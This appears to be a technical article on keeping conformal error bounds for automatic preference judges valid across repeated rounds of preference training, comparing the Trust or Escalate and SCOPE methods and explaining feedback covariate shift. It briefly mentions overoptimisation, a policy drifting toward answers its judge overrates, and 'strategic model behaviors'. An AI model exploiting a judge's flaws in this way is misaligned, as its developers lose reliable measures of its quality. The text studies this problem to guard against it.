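# Keeping error bounds on automatic preference judges valid through repeated rounds of preference training

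## How automatic judges supply labels for preference training

Preference training is a stage of language model development in which the model learns from comparisons. Each comparison consists of a request, two answers and a verdict on which answer is better, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the better one. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI credited for much of the first ChatGPT's success. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places RLHF within post-training, the work done on a model after it has learned to predict text from the internet. When a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics, developers now train the model on the program's verdicts. They use preference training for qualities that no program can check, such as tone or the clarity of an explanation.

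The verdicts originally came from people, who are slow and expensive. Lambert mentions data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million, which groups outside the large companies could not afford. Developers therefore increasingly use another model, the *judge*, to compare answers. Judges get some comparisons wrong, and recent statistical methods let a developer bound how often. But the bound is calculated from a sample of answers from a model that training then changes.

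### Pairs, human labels and two kinds of judge

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it and a label saying which answer is better. A judge errs on a pair when its label differs from the human label, which is the reference standard. This is a convention, since people also disagree with each other. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses the majority vote where several people labelled the same pair. Many experiments replace people with a stronger model, called a *gold judge*. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) uses a model with 7 billion parameters as the gold judge for judges with 70 and 160 million. This makes large experiments affordable, but the results apply to people only to the extent that the gold judge resembles them.

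Judges come in two kinds. A *reward model* is a language model that developers have fine-tuned on human-labelled pairs until it gives each answer a single score $R(x, y)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. The usual way to turn two scores into a preference is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_0 \text{ better than } y_1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(R(x, y_1) - R(x, y_0)\big)}$$

Scores of 2 and 1 give the first answer a probability of 0.73, and equal scores give 0.5.

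A *prompted judge* is a general-purpose model that receives instructions and the answers, and replies with a choice or a grade. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained small models against judges of both kinds, including three sizes of GPT-5. In one experiment in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was both the model being trained to plan alignment experiments and its grader, while Claude Opus 4.5 stood in for the human expert. The difference between the two kinds of judge matters little for the error bounds, because the bounds need only a label and a confidence score, and either kind can supply both.

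### One round on one prompt

The model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the policy defines a probability distribution over all possible answers. A *round* is one cycle of sampling answers, labelling pairs of them and updating the policy.

For example, the policy might produce two answers to the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue." One explains in three sentences that air scatters blue light more than red. The other is longer and friendlier, but claims that the sky reflects the sea. The judge picks the first with a confidence of 0.85, and this choice becomes the pair's label without a human looking at either answer.

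The update depends on the algorithm. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the labelled pair itself, by lowering the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y^+$ is the answer that the judge picked, $y^-$ is the other answer, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets how strongly training ties the policy to that copy. At the start, the policy and the copy agree, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.693. If the update makes the scattering answer one and a half times as likely and the sea answer half as likely, the bracket becomes $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to 0.640. If the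 judge had picked the sea answer, the same arithmetic would have pushed the policy the other way, because the formula treats right and wrong labels the same.

The original DPO trains on pairs that existed before training began. *Online* DPO draws pairs from the current policy during training. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) summarises an early version with a prompted judge, the online AI feedback of Guo and colleagues. At each iteration, the current policy writes two answers and the judge picks one.

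In classical RLHF, the judge is a reward model that scores single answers instead of labelling pairs. People first label pairs of answers, and the reward model learns from those labels. A reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the policy to raise the reward model's score. The algorithm subtracts the penalty $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\big)$ from that score. The penalty grows as an answer becomes more likely than it was under the starting policy. Any two scores imply a label, so one can still ask how often the judge disagrees with human preferences, as in online DPO. The bounds apply most directly to online DPO, because the judge's labels are its training data.

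### What changes from round to round

An update also makes other answers that resemble the winner more likely, so when the sky prompt comes up again, the policy will probably write two short answers that both mention scattering. The judge then has to choose between answers that differ more subtly, and it may be better or worse at that than it was at spotting the answer about the sea.

The policy changes in every round by design, but the developer chooses whether the judge changes too. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) uses one small off-the-shelf reward model throughout, and contrasts this with self-rewarding training, in which the policy judges its own answers. In self-rewarding training, if the current policy is the judge, every update to the policy also updates the judge. Singhal and colleagues, in *D2PO* (2024), keep a separate judge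 and continue training it on new gold labels while the policy trains. Wolf and colleagues train a new reward model in each round on labels for the latest policy's answers.

An error bound applies to only one judge, so a developer who retrains the judge has to recompute the bound, even if the answers being judged have not changed. In the simplest case, the judge stays fixed while the policy changes.

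The prompts and the human preferences should stay the same from round to round. Researchers keep them fixed in experiments. Wolf and colleagues use one prompt dataset and one gold judge for every round, and Oh and colleagues fix the pool of prompts. Outside experiments, we can only assume that prompts and preferences stay the same. Users start asking about other things, and a second team of annotators may weigh friendliness against accuracy differently from the first.

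The rule for forming pairs is a third item, and it is easier to overlook. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, sample several answers to an open-ended prompt, score them all with a reward model and pair the best with the worst. The baseline in *Random Is Hard to Beat* draws pairs at random. A judge's error rate may differ between random pairs and best-against-worst pairs, even when the same policy generated all the answers.

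### Every batch, or a few large rounds

The length of a round varies widely. At one extreme, the policy updates after every batch of prompts and generates the next answers with its new parameters, so a training run contains thousands of short rounds. At the other, a developer generates a large set of answers, labels them all and trains on the whole set before generating again. Wolf and colleagues run four rounds.

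Lanchantin and colleagues varied $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the answers, while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on requests from real users. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares answers, the starting model won 27.3% of comparisons. DPO on answers generated once, before training, raised this to 53.2%. Refreshing after every update gave 83.1%, and refreshing after every tenth gave 81.6%, about the same given the standard errors of one point. On mathematics, where a checker replaced the judge, even a hundred updates between refreshes did not measurably reduce performance.

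Developers have a strong reason to keep drawing fresh answers, so they are unlikely to preserve valid error bounds by training only on the answers they started with. They can probably pause at times, since a policy that writes its answers with slightly old parameters learns nearly as well. The policy does not change during a pause, so someone can check the judge. It is less clear how long developers can go between pauses on open-ended requests, because on that task the experiment tested no interval between ten updates and never refreshing the answers.

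How much the answers change within a round also depends on the training method. In a large round of online DPO, one fixed policy generates all the answers before training on them begins. In a round of PPO, the policy keeps generating new answers as it learns while the reward model stays frozen, so the answers can drift a long way before the round ends. In the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, a PPO round lasted 6,000 steps.

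### Checking a judge, and measuring how far a policy has moved

To check a judge, a developer needs a *calibration set* of answer pairs with human labels. The developer uses it to set a threshold, the confidence that the judge must reach before training uses its label. Suppose the set has 500 pairs. With the threshold at 0.7, the judge labels 350 pairs and disagrees with the human label on 42 of those, or 12%. With the threshold at 0.8, it labels 250 and disagrees on 20, or 8%. A developer who will tolerate 10% disagreement (the *target level*, written $\alpha$) chooses 0.8.

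The judge *abstains* on the remaining 250 pairs, meaning it supplies no label. Those pairs drop out of training or go to a person or a stronger judge. The *acceptance rate* in this example is 250 out of 500, or 50%, and the *accepted error rate* is 8%. Papers often call the acceptance rate "coverage".

So far this describes 500 pairs that people have already labelled. Extending it to new pairs requires an assumption, usually *exchangeability*. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) informally describes this as the data being equally likely to appear in any order. If one new pair is added to the 500, the chance that the judge is least confident about that pair is exactly 1 in 501, barring ties. Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable, so the assumption holds in round one, provided the calibration pairs came from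 the same policy, prompts and pairing rule as the new pairs. Methods that turn a calibration set into a guarantee in this way, without a model of how the data arise, are called *conformal methods*.

After an update the new answers come from a different distribution, and one needs a measure of how different. The one that appears in most training code is the *KL divergence*:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

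The KL divergence of a new policy from an old one is the average, over answers the new policy writes, of the logarithm of the factor by which each answer's probability has changed. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, which the old policy gives equally often and the new one gives 80% and 20% of the time. The divergence is then $0.8 \log 1.6 + 0.2 \log 0.4 \approx 0.19$ nats. The penalty in RLHF, averaged over the policy's answers, is $\beta$ times this divergence, with the starting policy as the old one.

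*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. In the two-answer example it is 0.3, since the first answer went from 50% to 80%. It runs from 0 to 1, whereas the KL divergence has no upper limit. It is useful here because "the judge accepts this pair and gets it wrong" is an event, so the distance limits how much the probability of that error can change. Judges see pairs, so the distance that applies is the one between distributions of pairs, which is larger than the one for single answers. In the example, the chance that two independent draws both give the first answer rises from 25% to 64%, so the distance is 0.39.

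### The judge in round five

Suppose a developer has certified a judge on answers from the first policy. The judge accepts about half of all pairs, and its labels on those pairs disagree with humans at most 10% of the time. These figures are realistic. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested four judges on a standard set of chatbot answers, and at a 10% target, three of them accepted between 50% and 54% of pairs. If each round contains 10,000 pairs, about 5,000 labels enter training in round one, and the certificate allows for up to about 500 wrong ones on average.

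By round five, the policy has gone through four updates. The judge and its threshold are the same, and the judge may still accept half of the pairs. The developer can observe that acceptance rate directly but needs new human labels to measure the error rate. What can the developer justifiably claim about the error rate without those labels?

The 10% bound would still hold if the updates had not changed the policy, but it would not cover the fifth policy's answers if the first policy could not have written any of them. Real training lies between these extremes. The policy may also drift towards the answers that the judge overrates, which researchers call overoptimisation.

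There are three proposals for keeping an error bound valid as the policy changes. The first is to reweight the old human labels, so that a calibration pair counts for more if the current policy is more likely than the first policy to have written its answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such weights to retrain a reward model without new labels. The second is to collect new human labels on a sample of the current policy's answers and use them to reset the threshold. The third is to limit how far the policy may move. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a safe old policy to decide how far a new one may depart from it, but its experiments cover tasks such as medical question answering and molecule design, not preference judges.

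## Bounding a judge's error rate before training starts

Jung and colleagues consider a job with a million answer pairs, too many for people to label. They propose that people label a few hundred, enough to set the judge's threshold once, and leave the rest to the judge. A poor judge abstains more often, but the labels it does supply should meet the same error target. Badshah and colleagues describe calibration as a layer that developers can add to any existing judge without retraining it. In their experiments, 200 human labels gave most of the benefit. If one calibration lasted for a whole training run, developers would need only a small, one-off set of human labels.

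The two methods differ in how they measure confidence, in how they choose the threshold and in what they guarantee.

### Trust or Escalate

A threshold works well only if the judge is more often right when its confidence is high. The probability that a judge gives to its own label can serve as a measure of confidence, but it usually overstates how often the judge is right. On AlpacaEval, a set of instructions with pairs of answers, GPT-4-turbo's confidence differed from its rate of agreement with people by 22 percentage points on average.

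Jung and colleagues instead measure confidence with *simulated annotators*. They prompt the judge about the same pair five times, each time with five examples of how a particular person labelled other pairs, and average the five probabilities. For the two answers about the blue sky, the judge might prefer the scattering answer with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.6, 0.85 and 0.7, for a confidence of 0.80. On AlpacaEval, this reduced the average gap from 22 points to 9.5. A control with random labels in the examples reduced it to 11.3, so most of the improvement comes from averaging over varied prompts and only a little from imitating real people.

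Next comes the threshold. Suppose that at some threshold the judge accepts $m$ calibration pairs and disagrees with the human label on $k$ of them. If the true accepted error rate is $R$, then $k$ follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $m$ tosses of a biased coin. One can therefore calculate an exact upper bound on the error rate:

$$\hat R^{+} = \sup\big\{R : P(\text{Bin}(m, R) \le k) \ge \delta\big\}$$

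The bound is the highest error rate at which the probability of $k$ or fewer errors is at least $\delta$. Jung and colleagues use $\delta = 0.1$, so the true error rate exceeds the bound for at most 10% of calibration sets.

The bound holds for a single threshold fixed in advance. If a developer tries a hundred thresholds and keeps the best, it is more likely that one passes by chance. The standard correction divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds, which makes each test very strict. Jung and colleagues instead use *fixed-sequence testing*. They start with a threshold near 1, move down in a fixed order, stop as soon as the upper bound exceeds the target level $\alpha$, and use the last threshold that passed.

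A single $\delta$ is enough for the whole search. Suppose 0.7 is the first threshold in the sequence whose true error rate exceeds the target. The search can end at a threshold whose true error rate is too high only if it has passed 0.7, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The published proof omits this step and applies the bound for a fixed threshold directly to the chosen one. So with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of the calibration set, the judge's accepted labels agree with people at a rate of at least $1 - \alpha$.

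The "escalate" step sends pairs on which the judge abstains to a stronger judge. Jung and colleagues set the stronger judge's threshold using the calibration pairs on which the earlier judge abstained. With three judges, each bound is allowed a failure probability of $\delta/3$, so the chance that any of them fails is at most $\delta$. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the three judges' error rates, so it cannot exceed the highest of them.

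Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo on 1,000 random splits of each dataset into calibration and test pairs, using 500 pairs for calibration. They aimed for 85% agreement on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous chatbots. The cascade accepted 63.2% of pairs and met the target in 91.0% of splits, close to the 90% that $\delta = 0.1$ implies. GPT-4-turbo made only 17.5% of the judgements. When GPT-4-turbo judged alone, with its stated confidence taken as the probability of agreement, it accepted 95.2% of pairs but met the target in 0.1% of splits. On summaries of Reddit posts, where the target was 90%, the cascade accepted 55.7% of pairs and met the target in 90.8% of splits.

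At the 85% target, the full cascade, which uses five prompts per pair to simulate five annotators, cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every pair. With one simulated annotator, the cost fell to about two-thirds of the GPT-4-turbo baseline, and the acceptance rate fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

People also agree more often on the pairs that the cascade accepts. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels for each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs. On average, 90% of annotators sided with the majority on accepted pairs, and 82% on pairs where the cascade abstained. Training a policy only on accepted pairs therefore exposes it to fewer of the comparisons on which people disagree.

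### SCOPE

Badshah and colleagues derive confidence from a known weakness of prompted judges, which often favour whichever answer comes first. SCOPE shows the judge each pair in both orders. Suppose the judge gives the scattering answer a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. The average is $\bar p = 0.6$, and the uncertainty score is the entropy of that average:

$$s = -\big[\bar p \ln \bar p + (1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)\big]$$

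Here $s$ is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69, so the judge will probably abstain. If it had given the scattering answer a probability of 0.95 in both orders, $s$ would be 0.20. Computing the score takes only two short runs of the judge per pair, but it requires the judge's probabilities, which some commercial models do not expose.

The threshold $\lambda$ is now a ceiling on uncertainty. Let $S$ be 1 if the judge accepts a pair ($s \le \lambda$) and 0 if it abstains, and let $E$ be 1 if its label is wrong and 0 if it is right. The loss on each pair is

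$$L = S\,(E - \alpha)$$

With a target error rate $\alpha$ of 10%, the loss is $-0.1$ for an accepted correct label, $0.9$ for an accepted wrong label, and $0$ for an abstention. If the expected loss is zero or less, the error rate among accepted labels is at most $\alpha$. SCOPE picks the loosest threshold at which the losses on the calibration set add up to $-1$ or less. The margin of 1 allows for one new pair, which can add at most 0.9. If no threshold meets this condition, the judge abstains on every pair.

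Badshah and colleagues ran their four judges, all open-weight models, on three benchmarks, with 2,000 pairs from each. They excluded ties, used half of the pairs for calibration and averaged over 1,000 random splits. At the 10% target, the average accepted error rate lay between 9.7% and 9.9% for every judge on every benchmark. Acceptance rates varied much more:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B |
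|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 24.6% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 54.3% |
| RewardBench | 59.4% | 89.2% | 98.3% | 93.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 43.0% | 46.6% | 55.1% | 58.3% |

Qwen2.5-32B, asked in both orders, is wrong on only 10.6% of all RewardBench pairs, so it has to drop very few to reach 10%, which explains the high figures on that benchmark. Judges accept fewer pairs under stricter targets. At 5%, Llama-3.1-70B accepted 7.2% of MT-Bench pairs and Qwen2.5-7B accepted 1.8%.

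Noise in the human labels also reduces acceptance. When Badshah and colleagues randomly flipped 10% of the calibration labels, Qwen2.5-14B's acceptance rate on MT-Bench fell from 50.6% to 13.7%, and with 20% flipped it fell to zero. The error rate against the clean labels stayed below the target throughout. Random annotator mistakes make the judge look worse than it is and the threshold stricter than necessary. Mistakes that annotators and the judge share would have the opposite effect, but the experiment did not test these.

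In Badshah and colleagues' tests on MT-Bench, SCOPE accepted more pairs than Trust or Escalate, which accepted between 17% and 23%. The comparison probably understates Trust or Escalate's acceptance rate, because Badshah and colleagues counted the votes of five simulated annotators, which allows only three levels of confidence, whereas Jung and colleagues average probabilities to get a continuous score. The two methods also offer different guarantees, and the stronger guarantee requires accepting fewer pairs.

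### On average, or for the calibration set in hand

If the target error rate is 10% and the judge accepts 200 calibration pairs at a given threshold, SCOPE's rule becomes $k - 0.1 \times 200 \le -1$, which allows 19 errors, or 9.5%. Trust or Escalate uses the exact binomial bound, which at 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$) allows at most 12 errors, or 6%. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of 12 or fewer errors would be 3.2%, but the chance of 13 or fewer would be 5.7%, which is above the 5% limit.

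Suppose the true error rate at that threshold is 12%. The judge would still make 19 or fewer errors on about 16% of calibration sets, and SCOPE's rule would accept the threshold in those cases. The judge would make 12 or fewer errors on less than 1% of calibration sets.

The two rules differ this much because they guarantee different things. SCOPE's guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that a developer might have drawn. It pools the errors and acceptances from all of them, so sets that lead to too strict a threshold can offset sets that lead to one that is too loose. Trust or Escalate limits the proportion of calibration sets that lead to too loose a threshold. It guarantees that $P_D\big(R(D) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1 - \delta$, where $R(D)$ is the true error rate among accepted judgments after calibration on the set $D$.

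A bound on the average error rate can still be exceeded in many individual splits. As a baseline, Jung and colleagues gave GPT-4-turbo the loosest threshold that kept its calibration error rate below the target, with no safety margin. It met the target in 54% of splits on Chatbot Arena and 48% on the Reddit summaries. SCOPE's rule is stricter by only one error, so it should do only slightly better on the same test. Badshah and colleagues report the spread for one judge, Skywork-Critic, which is fine-tuned to compare answers. On MT-Bench, its error rate on accepted pairs averaged 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so it must have exceeded 10% in a large minority of splits. Some of that spread is sampling error in the test half, where about 380 accepted pairs give a standard error of 1.5 points.

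A developer about to start a training run has one calibration set and will use its threshold for every label. The high-probability guarantee is the right one here, because a guarantee that holds only on average across calibration sets doesn't protect a developer whose set happens to contain unusually few errors. An average guarantee suits an organisation that calibrates many judges and cares about the total number of wrong labels. The high-probability guarantee allows a lower error rate, but the difference shrinks as the calibration set grows. With 2,000 accepted pairs, SCOPE allows 199 errors and the binomial bound allows about 177, or 8.9%.

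### A judge whose confidence means nothing

According to SCOPE's theorem, the ratio of expected accepted errors to expected acceptances is at most $\alpha$ for exchangeable data and any judge. A simple counterexample is a judge that is wrong on 25% of pairs and whose uncertainty score is a random number unrelated to whether it is right. No threshold on that score can improve on 25%, so at a target of 10% the judge should abstain on every pair.

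With the calibration pairs ordered from least to most uncertain, the rule is satisfied if the judge is right on the first ten, because their losses add up to $-1$. This happens with probability $0.75^{10}$, or 5.6%. An early error followed by a longer run of correct labels can also satisfy the rule, and with a large calibration set the total probability is about 7%. In those cases the judge starts accepting new pairs and mislabels 25% of them, because the score contains no information about the new pairs either. In the other 93% of cases it accepts nothing and so supplies no labels, which leaves the ratio in the theorem at 0.25.

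The data in this example are independent draws, so exchangeability is not the problem. The mistake is in one step of the proof, which is still there in the version in the ICML 2026 proceedings:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(Z_{n+1}, \hat\lambda)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} L(Z_i, \hat\lambda)\Big]$$

Here $Z_1$ to $Z_n$ are the calibration pairs, $Z_{n+1}$ is the new pair and $\hat\lambda$ is the chosen threshold. The equation would be correct if the choice of $\hat\lambda$ treated all $n+1$ pairs alike. But SCOPE chooses $\hat\lambda$ using only the first $n$ pairs, so that their losses add up to a negative number. With the uninformative judge, the left side is positive, since each accepted label has an average loss of 0.15, while the right side is negative.

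Earlier work on *conformal risk control*, the family of methods that SCOPE extends, avoids this problem by assuming that the loss is *monotone*, meaning that a stricter threshold never increases it. Because $\hat\lambda$ is always at least as strict as the threshold one would choose knowing all $n+1$ pairs, its loss is then no higher. SCOPE's loss is not monotone, because when the threshold loosens enough to admit a pair, the loss on that pair falls from 0 to $-0.1$ if the judge is right and rises to $0.9$ if it is wrong. Badshah and colleagues note that the rule need not be monotone in the threshold, but they treat this only as a reason to take the loosest threshold that satisfies the rule.

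*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) showed that, for some non-monotonic losses, the standard procedure can let the expected loss come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the original proof into two parts. Monotonicity makes the chosen threshold stable, meaning roughly that adding one more pair would hardly change the result, and this stability controls the loss. A method without monotonicity therefore has to establish stability in some other way.

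Prinster and colleagues, whose main subject is limiting how far a policy moves, prove a result of this kind. They bound the expected loss by $\alpha + K\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ measures how much the threshold moves when one calibration point changes, and $K$ limits how fast the loss can change with the threshold. SCOPE's loss jumps at each pair's own score, so no finite $K$ exists. Their procedure also starts from the safest setting and stops at the first violation. Applied directly to SCOPE's loss, it would stop at that first setting, because the losses sum to 0 when nothing is accepted and the rule requires a negative sum.

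*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives finite-sample limits on how far the expected loss can exceed its target, for any bounded loss. That suggests a way to repair SCOPE's guarantee, though a weaker one results. If the expected value of $S(E-\alpha)$ exceeds zero by at most $\eta$, then

$$\text{accepted error rate} \le \alpha + \frac{\eta}{\text{acceptance rate}}$$

where both rates are taken over calibration sets as well as new pairs. For a judge that accepts half of all pairs, an excess of 0.005 raises the bound from 10% to 11%. For one that accepts 1%, the same excess raises it to 60%. The uninformative judge is an extreme case. With 500 calibration pairs, its acceptance rate averaged over calibration sets is well below 1%, so a tiny excess in the loss is enough to produce an error rate of 25%.

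This also explains why SCOPE performed so well in its experiments. Most judges accepted between 40% and 98% of pairs, and their scores were informative. With 1,000 calibration pairs, 500 of them accepted, the rule allows 49 errors. That is an error rate of 9.8%, almost exactly what Badshah and colleagues measured on new pairs. Choosing the threshold on the same calibration pairs introduced very little bias.

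The experiments are less informative about weak judges. On JudgeBench, a set of hard reasoning and coding comparisons, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the reference labels only 58% of the time. SCOPE accepted 2.3% of pairs on average, and the accepted error rate averaged 5.2% with a standard deviation of 8.6 points. The error average appears to count a split with no accepted pairs as error-free, since the results with flipped labels list error rates of zero next to acceptance rates of zero. Counted this way, the uninformative judge would average an error rate of about 1.8% (7% of 25%) and would seem to meet a 10% target easily. A low average is therefore weak evidence when a judge rarely accepts anything.

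SCOPE's rule is still a reasonable way to choose a threshold when the judge is good and accepts many pairs. A developer who needs a guarantee should check the threshold with a binomial bound, preferably on labelled pairs that were not used to choose it. This check is hard to pass by luck. At 95% confidence, a judge needs 29 correct labels in a row before the bound on its error rate falls to 10%, and the uninformative judge would achieve this about once in 4,000 attempts.

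### When higher confidence does not mean fewer errors

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* that the guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* rests on an assumption Jung and colleagues did not establish, that the error rate rises steadily as the confidence threshold falls. On 500 further AlpacaEval examples, they found that GPT-4's agreement with people did not always increase with its confidence, even when simulated annotators were used to estimate that confidence.

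Their alternative is to learn the confidence score with a small neural network, which takes the judge's probabilities under many different sets of example labels and outputs a single number. Training penalises the network unless pairs the judge got right score at least a margin $\gamma$ higher than pairs it got wrong. Jin and colleagues prove a bound on how often the network will misorder new pairs. The bound is the rate of margin violations in the training data plus a term that grows with the size of the network's weights and shrinks as $\gamma$ increases. A larger margin is harder to achieve on noisy data, so the training procedure adjusts $\gamma$ as it goes. The method needs about 3,000 additional training examples per dataset, six times the size of the calibration set.

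The comparison between simulated annotators and the learned score used two cascades of three open-weight judges, with a target of 85% agreement and $\delta = 0.1$. A valid procedure should therefore meet the target in about 90% of splits or more. In the first cascade, simulated annotators met it in 90.8% of splits on AlpacaEval and 90.2% on Chatbot Arena, but in only 73.6% on the Reddit summaries and 46.9% on HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the second cascade, their rates ranged from 37.0% to 74.0%. The learned score did better in every case, but on HH-RLHF it still met the target in only 51.6% of splits in the first cascade and 42.8% in the second.

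Violated monotonicity cannot fully explain these failures, because the argument given above for fixed-sequence testing requires only an order fixed in advance and a valid bound at each step. If confidence ranks pairs badly, the search should stop early and the judge should accept fewer pairs, but the guarantee should still hold. Yet when Jin and colleagues used the judge's own probability as the score on HH-RLHF, one cascade accepted 58.6% of pairs and met the target in none of the 1,000 splits. Sampling error in the test pairs can lower a 90% success rate, but not to zero. More likely, the search departed from the fixed order, or the calibration and test pairs were not exchangeable.

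Their bound on misordering concerns how well the score ranks pairs, so it does not replace the bound on errors either. A judge can rank its labels perfectly and still be wrong on more than 10% of those above any given threshold. The learned score can offer a higher acceptance rate at the same target. On AlpacaEval it accepted 38.4% of pairs in the first cascade, against 34.1% for simulated annotators. Whichever score a developer chooses, the results of Jin and colleagues are a reason to split the labelled pairs many times and count how often the target is met before relying on the theorem.

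### What the authors concede about shift

Both guarantees require exchangeability, and both teams tested their methods without it. Jung and colleagues split the Chatbot Arena data so that no chatbot appeared in both parts, then calibrated on one and tested on the other. The cascade still met its target in more than 90% of splits at every level they tried. At the 85% target, it accepted 55.4% of pairs, compared with 63.2% in the original experiment. So the bound can hold when different models write the answers, at least when both sets of models are ordinary chatbots answering similar questions.

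The SCOPE experiments involved a larger shift, because each judge was calibrated on one benchmark and tested on another, with a target error rate of 10%. Thresholds transferred well between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena for most judges, although Qwen2.5-7B reached an error rate of 12.2% in one direction. Thresholds from these harder benchmarks were too strict for RewardBench, where error rates fell to between 3.5% and 6.7%. With thresholds from RewardBench, all four judges exceeded the target on both of the other benchmarks, with error rates from 14.9% to 20.3%. Badshah and colleagues list shift among their limitations, including shift from "strategic model behaviors", and advise recalibrating on the target distribution whenever possible.

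The worst of these cases was Qwen2.5-32B on Chatbot Arena. With its RewardBench threshold, it accepted 98.2% of RewardBench pairs and was wrong on 9.8% of those. On Chatbot Arena, it accepted 97.7% and was wrong on 20.3%. A developer watching only the acceptance rate would have seen almost no change while the error rate doubled. Neither group tested the judge on answers from models trained on its own labels.

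## Why a policy update breaks the bound, and by how much

A developer calibrates the judge on 500 pairs from the first policy, and training then produces a second policy. If someone mixed one pair from the second policy into the 500, a reader could often pick it out. The second policy has learnt to mention scattering, so a pair in which both answers mention it is a good guess. This would be impossible if the 501 pairs were exchangeable, so the guarantees in *Trust or Escalate* and SCOPE do not cover the new pair.

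### What changes and what stays the same

The judge's input is the prompt and both answers, $(x, y_0, y_1)$. A policy update changes how often each input occurs, but it does not change the distribution of human preference labels for a given input, as long as the annotators and their instructions stay the same. This is called *covariate shift*.

The definition has to use the full input. The judge's chance of error given only the prompt changes between rounds, because the prompt comes with different answers. Its chance of error given only its confidence can also change. For example, the judge might be right on 90% of the pairs it labels with 0.85 confidence in round one but only 75% in round five, because different pairs receive that confidence.

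Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), extended conformal methods to this setting, for cases where one knows or can estimate how much more likely each input has become. They assume that the new distribution does not depend on the calibration data. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, studied a case where it does. A protein engineer measures some proteins, fits a model to the measurements and uses the model to propose a better protein, so the measurements influence which protein comes next. Fannjiang and colleagues call this *feedback covariate shift* and define it in three steps:

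1. The initial inputs are independent draws from one distribution, and each receives a label.
2. These inputs and labels determine a new input distribution. They may do so in any way that ignores their order.
3. The next input comes from the new distribution, and its label depends on the input in the same way as before.

Training on a judge's labels fits this definition when the calibrated threshold decides which labels the policy learns from. For example, the judge may overrate friendly answers that contain a factual slip, like the one about the sea, usually with a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8. If the calibration set happens to contain few pairs with such answers, the threshold comes out at 0.7. The policy then trains on the judge's wrong labels for these pairs and learns to give more friendly answers with slips. With a more typical calibration set, the threshold would be 0.8 and the judge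 would abstain on these pairs. An unlucky calibration set therefore makes the threshold too loose and also makes the policy produce more of the answers that the judge mislabels at that threshold.

If the developer instead trained on every label and used the threshold only to report an error rate, the policy would not depend on the calibration set, and the shift would be ordinary covariate shift.

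Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extend the definition to many rounds, with each new input depending on everything observed so far. This version applies to the judge in round five because the threshold has already filtered the labels in four rounds of training. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, also treat repeated policy updates as feedback covariate shift, and point out that high-probability guarantees for independent data do not directly apply. A weaker guarantee still holds, and one can calculate how much weaker it is.

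### The worst case

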